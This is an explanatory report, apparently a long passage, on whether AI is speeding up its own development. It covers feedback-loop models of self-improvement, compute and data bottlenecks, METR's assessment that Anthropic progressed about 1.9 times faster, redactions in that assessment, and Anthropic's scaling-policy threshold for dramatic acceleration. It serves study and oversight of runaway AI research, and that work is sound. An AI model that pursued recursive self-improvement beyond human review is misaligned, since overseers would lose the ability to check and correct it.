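When the total is 0.8, a process that is "fizzling out" still makes training a thousand times more efficient in under fourteen years, with no new staff or chips. At 1.2, the same gain takes about three and a half years, and a year or so later the equation gives an infinite value for *A*. The total can't stay above 1 forever, because no real quantity can become infinite.

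### Where 15 per cent and 9 per cent come from

Nobody has measured *b* directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large the effect of AI on research would have to be. They combine researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents into a single quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into a product:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

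The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. They assume that each has roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the last term. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on that index, and they assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds as many. In natural logarithms that is a slope of 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

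Each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by around 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The 9 per cent figure comes from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with its coding agent in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume no speed-up at the start, because studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. For the end point, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

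Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and they cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent per point. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and how hard it is for people to judge their own productivity. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because research needs chips as well.

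But an average over 16 points may be a poor guide to the latest ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, each of those brought a 19 per cent gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from threefold to tenfold. In the formula, a tenfold gain gives a return to research of 2.1 and a threshold of about 7 per cent, which would mean self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. However, it is hard to use the tenfold estimate without changing other numbers too. At 15 ECI points per tenfold gain, efficiency alone would add 15 points a year, almost the whole difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year apart.

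Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency is still tripling, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23 per cent.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The September version of the paper, which gives both figures, still describes the calibration as very rough. The gap between 9 and 15 is weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not started by mid-2026, and it gives hardly any information about 2027.

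### People, experiments, data and training compute

A feedback loop can also weaken because one input runs short while the others grow. Human labour is the most familiar example. Even if agents did 80 per cent of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher could get at most five times as much done. If agents took over another 10 per cent, the limit would rise to ten times. So *b* might stay low for years and then rise quickly as agents learned the last few tasks.

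Experimental compute is more disputed. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other work that never reached a product. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

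How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two that a company uses when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose a laboratory depends equally on both and gets the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers with the same chips. In the standard formula, its research effort rises 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, the effort less than doubles, even with a million times as many researchers.

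In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at changes in the relative price of researchers and compute. Their baseline model implied that researchers can readily replace compute, with an elasticity above 1, but their frontier experiments model implied that they can't.

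The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. Companies now use far more compute per researcher than they did ten years ago. That could mean they replaced expensive researchers with cheap compute, which would make the two good substitutes. But the models also grew. If a useful test has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model, a tenfold larger model means every test needs ten times as much compute, and the extra compute was only enough to keep up with model size. In that case, researchers and compute are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other.

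Data from four companies can't settle this, especially since the available headcounts often include people who aren't researchers. The data also end before agents did much research, so they show how well people, rather than agents, can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and measure how much progress each makes. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

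If *data* ran short, gains in efficiency would add less to capability. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better exercises for reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company may be able to gain from filtering only once, though models could keep writing new exercises. But a 2024 study of language models found that most algorithmic progress gets more out of each piece of data, so data need not run out.

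*Training compute* could stall improvement if better algorithms help only larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then keep producing better algorithms without increasing capability until someone built a larger data centre.

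Historical evidence shows that many past innovations helped large models most. But companies were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that suited a fixed supply. An AI that had to improve itself using a fixed stock of chips would look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many exist.

The most recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. In passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data over the next twelve months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and says it isn't confident.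 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

### Easy gains and temporary spurts

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but the person still has to climb for the rest. Measuring the harvest in the first hour would therefore overestimate how much the robot adds over a season.

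Later work at METR found this pattern in the public contest to speed up NanoGPT training. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each further 1 per cent of speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. A hundred times the budget would therefore not have achieved much more.

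The result may already be out of date. The Decoder, a technology site, points out that the study doesn't cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. A better model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, but the feedback sustains itself only if each new model finds enough of them to produce the next model. Testing a single model can't show whether that happens.

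Some gains have a fixed limit. If a routine runs at 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other parts of training have become hundreds of times faster and may still get much faster.

Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process, just as faster chip design doesn't shorten the months of manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. During the spurt, the total is above 1, and the measurements look exactly like the start of a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes many.

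A spurt could still matter a great deal. If it made training ten times more efficient in one year and then ended, the company would have made a gain that takes more than two years when efficiency triples annually.

### Acceleration in some abilities only

The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow part, which improves algorithms, and a broad part, which is useful in the rest of the economy. In principle, the narrow part could improve quickly while models hardly got better at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

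Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain reaches it. Suppose the total for the research loop is 1.1, so efficiency is accelerating, but every 1 per cent rise in efficiency lowers the share that passes through to broad capability by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. Models would keep getting better at ordinary work, but more and more slowly, while their research sped up.

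Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress have accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Its index may also be too broad to show whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that Epoch's index is influenced more by advanced mathematics, while Anthropic's version includes more coding and work by agents. He would watch Anthropic's version for signs of a feedback loop. A point gained through mathematics may add little to AI research, which is another reason to treat the 15 per cent threshold with care.

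The distinction between narrow and broad progress would be less clear in practice than in theory. A system that was good only at optimising algorithms might find one that let models learn a new job from a few examples, and its progress would then spread quickly to other kinds of work.

### The slower loop through revenue

So far the chips have stayed fixed. If better models earn more money and the company spends it on compute and data, those inputs also grow because of AI, and they no longer count as outside help. With *a*, *b* and *c* as before, the condition becomes

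*bc* ÷ (1 − *a*) + *yt* + *cye* ÷ (1 − *a*) > 1.

Here *y* is the effect of capability on revenue, *t* is the combined effect of training compute and data on capability, and *e* is the effect on research of more compute for experiments and agents. The first term is the research loop described earlier. The second is the loop in which revenue pays for bigger training runs, and the third is the loop in which revenue pays for more research.

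The earlier values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 make the first term 0.67, so improvement from research alone would stall. If *y* is 0.3, *t* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the second term adds 0.3 and the third adds 0.2, for a total of 1.17. With all three loops running, improvement accelerates, though no single loop would be enough.

The formula assumes that spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that investors still pay for most of their spending. Investors' expectations can therefore speed up the loop before revenue arrives, or break it while revenue is still growing. Data centres also take time to build, which delays the loop, and some are never built. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

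The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, where *y* is the effect of AI on total output. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of the economy, how fast returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and computing hardware, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. The effect on total output is still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

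### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives AI research a counterpart to the neutron count in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile:

*R* = *χg* ÷ *σ*.

The variable *g* is how much an improvement in AI research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction *χ* is how much of that potential remains after review, testing and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle.

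This is Cunningham and colleagues' condition in another form. If we measure capability on a logarithmic scale and assume no delays, *σ* corresponds to 1 − *a* and *χg* to *b* × *c*. With the earlier values, *R* is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Burtsev acknowledges the similarity, and his model adds several things to theirs.

One is *χ*, the share of the potential gain that survives, which depends on the company as much as on the model. If *g* is 3, *σ* is 1.5 and *χ* is 40 per cent, *R* is 0.8. If faster code review raises *χ* to 60 per cent, *R* rises to 1.2 without any change to the model. Anthropic reports that human review is now a bottleneck, which would be a case of low *χ*.

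Delay also limits the speed of self-improvement, because an improvement can't feed back until it reaches a working successor, however fast the research goes. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can't grow faster than ln *R* divided by the length of that cycle. With *R* at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. A three-month cycle would halve that minimum.

The reproduction number can also fall. If a research approach has a limit, *σ* rises as capability nears it. In one version of the model, *σ* is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at four-fifths of the way. With a realised gain of 5, the reproduction numbers at those points are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5, so the process amplifies itself at first and then stops unless somebody finds a new approach.

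Finally, companies learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and get another 0.4 from the other's, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, even though each would stall alone. On this view, secrecy between companies would slow the process, and someone measuring only one company could miss it.

All these numbers are illustrative, as are Burtsev's own scenarios. His most useful result for interpreting the evidence is that speed and amplification are different. In the basic model, doubling the number of people and chips speeds up progress but doesn't change *R*. A company can therefore progress very fast with *R* below 1, and a process whose *R* has just passed 1 can look ordinary for some time.

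### Whether software alone could run away

A better algorithm can spread to every chip a company owns in a day. Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued with several co-authors that AI could therefore accelerate very quickly through software alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers.
2. A company can then run a huge number of these researchers on the chips it already has.
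3. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do the work of at least twice as many researchers.
4. If a doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an acceleration, if it happened, would probably fit more than three years of progress into one, but was unlikely to fit more than ten.

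The fourth step depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set that return at 1, the boundary between speeding up and stalling, because their two growth rates happen to be equal. Davidson's argument would then hold with only a small extra boost, which might come if the new researchers were cleverer as well as more numerous.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* looked for evidence in other kinds of software, including chess programs. Good records of this kind are rare. The estimates can also overstate how productive research is, because some of a chess program's improvement comes from software progress elsewhere but is counted as the result of its developers' own work. An AI company that had automated its research would benefit less from outside progress if it got far ahead of everyone else.

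The need for compute to run experiments is the more serious objection, because it affects the third step. Research effort depends on chips as well as researchers. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of what companies spent on developing their leading models. If research effort responds to the number of researchers in that proportion, doubling the researchers without adding chips raises it by only 26 per cent, far less than the doubling the argument requires.

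However, that calculation holds only close to the present mix. If AI researchers can replace compute as easily as in Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, their contribution would grow as they became more plentiful. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, unless useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Researchers who pick better experiments also need fewer of them. The dispute about a software-only acceleration is therefore largely about which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is right, which they could not determine from their data.

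Forecasters were doubtful before the recent evidence. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Fifteen months later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

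Her argument is conditional on *a* + *b* × *c* exceeding 1. A doubled pace of progress could be the early part of a runaway, but it could also occur with a total of 0.8 if companies keep adding researchers and chips, or if agents have just made a new set of easy improvements.

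## Measuring whether AI already speeds up its own development

Showing that AI speeds up its own development requires evidence that progress has become faster and that AI, rather than extra chips or staff, is the cause.

Combined growth across several AI companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic makes up more of the total. The trend in the best model from any company can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Following a single company avoids this problem.

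It is harder to establish whether AI caused a speedup, because nobody can rerun the same company without AI. Investigators have to estimate how fast it would have progressed, using records of what went into the work and the opinions of the people who did it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to their list, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi, the information they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics that were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones.

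Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data. METR worked from records and interviews, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

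The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time. This puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect their tests. Few models have taken both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

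METR found that AECI scores, which measure performance on benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as they had before.

Much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

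From the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* offered possible reasons for such a jump. Mythos Preview may have been a larger kind of model, trained with more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, in which case later models might fall back towards the slower pace. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to those Epoch runs. The newer models make a one-off jump less likely, but the worry about internal benchmarks remains, because AECI consists mostly of them.

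### How firm the estimate is

Press reports give several ranges for METR's result. They describe different kinds of uncertainty:

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95 per cent confidence interval in the main analysis, which allows for error in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The estimates that result from other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are |
| About 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that the public can't see |

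The last range is informal. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Most of the project's staff settled on "around twice", but some disagreed.

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone relying on the benchmarks alone. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The same test scores can imply steady, slowing or accelerating progress, depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty. Suppose a company's models score 50 per cent in the first year, 73 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. If most tasks are of medium difficulty and the scores follow the usual S-shaped curve, these are two equal steps in ability. If the test has equally many tasks at every level of difficulty, the second step is only about two-thirds as large as the first, so progress is slowing. If the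 test has a long tail of extremely hard tasks, the second step can be nearly twice as large as the first, so progress is speeding up.

The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, but thinks Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025. If the company normally gains 15 points a year but gained only 12 a year during a slow stretch, a later gain of 23 points a year is 1.9 times the slow pace but only 1.5 times the normal one.

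METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Finally, the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

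On 20 November, METR published a separate update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes some evidence about messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that the models fell short on both tasks, but the models could still be improving at them quickly.

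### Chips, staff or AI

Before the assessment, METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

If a company's training compute grows fivefold every year, compute adds about the same number of points every year, so steady growth in compute doesn't make progress accelerate. For compute to explain an acceleration, it has to start growing much faster. Suppose a company has been gaining 15 points a year with fivefold growth in compute, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. Compute then accounts for about 10.5 of the 15 points. To gain 28.5 points a year with nothing else changed, the company would need about 24 points from compute, which would have to grow about 40-fold a year.

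METR had records of Anthropic's training compute and said it was confident that faster growth in that compute had not caused the acceleration. Faster growth would be hard to miss in those records. This is probably the firmest causal finding in the assessment, but it covers only training compute. More chips for experiments could also have helped the researchers, whether or not they used AI.

Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. METR thinks much of the early speed-up, in late 2025, probably had causes besides AI. It attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with a guess of about 80 per cent. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

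That guess implies a smaller effect of AI than the headline number. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, additional help from AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without that help, the company would have moved at about 1.18 times its old pace (1.9 − 0.72), so the help would have made it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The effect compared with no AI at all would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic already used some AI in the earlier period. If that had made the earlier work 10 per cent faster, the total effect would be nearly 1.8-fold.

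Most of this effect comes from AI helping people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions had mattered less so far, but METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role, including in some parts of model training.

### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis behind METR's tentative finding that no major bottleneck was in sight. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

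The public version therefore relies heavily on AECI, which was not a major basis for METR's own judgement. Outsiders can examine the 1.9-fold estimate and its weaknesses, but they can't see what persuaded most of the team that the answer was about two when other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

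Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

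The second reason is serious if the missing pages describe particular methods, but it's less obvious why it would apply to every estimate of how much those methods helped. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the findings looked, since it first sold shares to the public later that month. One solution would be to let more people read the full report without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

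### Alarm and doubt

Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a naive extrapolation of METR's finding puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He was less surprised than METR because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend. He also reads the assessment as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for 2026.

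Todd reached a similar date another way, by extending the trend in Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

METR was more cautious about the redacted evidence than Mowshowitz was. It said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted pages may strengthen the case for an acceleration without showing that it will continue. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was, but the curve could flatten well before full automation if choosing research questions is the last task handed over.

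Naam makes the best-developed objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. He blames the design of benchmarks, which need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong and so tend to leave out messy ones.

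Naam doesn't directly refute METR's finding. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. His data also concern tasks that AI completes, while METR describes a company where AI mostly helps people work faster. An agent that fails half its long tasks can still save an engineer a lot of time. But his evidence counts against predictions that people will soon drop out of the process, since those predictions depend on agents finishing long and messy tasks reliably.

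Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for more creative evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than METR's estimate might suggest. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them. The average answer in October was about 12 times, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

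A few enthusiasts can raise an average like this. If five people report gains of 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x but the mean is 3.1x. The forum post *wunan's shortform* cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users similarly reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x.

People may also mean different things by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses one reading of a fourfold gain, in which AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The article describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Someone answering a quick poll is more likely to be thinking of the tasks that AI made faster.

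Even an accurate answer about how much faster people work wouldn't give the company's overall speedup. Suppose a project spends half its time on people's work and half waiting for training runs. If people work 12 times as fast and the runs take as long as before, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its old time, a speedup of only about 1.8 times. AI also leads people to do work they would once have skipped. An engineer who used to make one chart a day may now make 12, but if 11 of them answer questions that nobody would have spent an hour on before, the day's work isn't worth 12 times as much.

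The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed is a trial that METR ran in 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how it worked:

1. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years.
2. Each of them supplied a list of real tasks, from fixing bugs to adding features.
3. METR randomly divided the tasks into those where the programmer could use AI and those where AI was forbidden.
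4. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

When AI was allowed, most of the developers chose the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

This result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers. The tools were early, and the programmers already knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI accelerates developers, as part of an effort to better measure AI's effect on AI research. Such trials have also become harder to run, because programmers who rely on agents may refuse to do certain tasks without them. If they withhold those tasks, the trial loses the cases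 where AI helps most.

The gap between belief and measurement is more likely to have lasted. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, someone who thinks AI cut the time by a fifth must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, an overestimate of about half. An error of the same size at Anthropic would bring the 12-fold figure down to about eight, still far above two. So misjudgement alone probably doesn't explain the difference, and the waiting time and the extra low-value work must account for much of it. Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, said the trial could not explain why people misjudged their speed.

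Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put this figure into several standard economic models. He assumed that code was as good and as concise per line as before, and all the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

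The gain depends on how much coding matters to research. In one common formula, if coding accounts for a third of research output, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold and research rises about 1.6-fold. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

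### Anthropic's reports and its threshold

These measurements matter in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic covers that risk in its published risk reports, which METR has reviewed.

METR criticized the first report it reviewed, from February 2026. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but said the evidence in the report didn't establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Besides its doubts about the staff survey, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could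 greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

By August, Anthropic believed that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure further improvement.

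METR could also read the private version, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

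METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up kept changing over the autumn. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz, and the Haiku 5.5 card then put it at 1.7-fold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

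Whether a speed-up reaches a factor of two depends partly on the comparison. METR's figure of 1.9 is Anthropic's pace relative to its own past pace, whatever caused the change. Benzinga describes the August figure as a comparison with the same work done without AI. Measured that way, the speed-up would be something like 1.6 to 1.8 if, as METR guesses, AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though the range of uncertainty easily includes two. A threshold that depends on such a comparison is hard to enforce, because a company can be near it for months while reasonable people disagree about whether it has crossed it.

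McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

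## Whether the process could run without outside help

METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mostly by helping people rather than replacing them. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training.

"Without outside help" can mean without human data, human judgement, human researchers, or the human economy that supplies a system's chips and power. A system can be independent in one of these ways and still rely on people for the rest.

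| Without human… | Strongest demonstration | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Data | AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from no human games | The rules, the learning method and the chips |
| Judgement | Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover trained for 200 rounds on proofs that only a computer had checked | The target theorems, and instructions for judging the practice theorems |
| Researchers | Shi and colleagues' agents ran the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks | The pretrained model, the starting package, the rules of the search and the competition that scored it |
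| Economy | None, although robots in some factories help to build robots | Designs, most parts, repairs, power and customers |

It also matters whether people helped once or have to keep helping. The text that today's models learned from would still exist if everybody stopped writing, but a process that needs a reviewer to approve every change stops when no reviewer is available.

The demonstration that ran without researchers is the most relevant to building a successor. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier public demonstrations of autonomous machine-learning research used models with about 124 million weights, some 240 times smaller than theirs. They think any system that deserves the label "recursive self-improvement" must eventually be able to do all the post-training for a leading model. But their agents started from a model that others had already pretrained, and pretraining is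 normally the more expensive stage.

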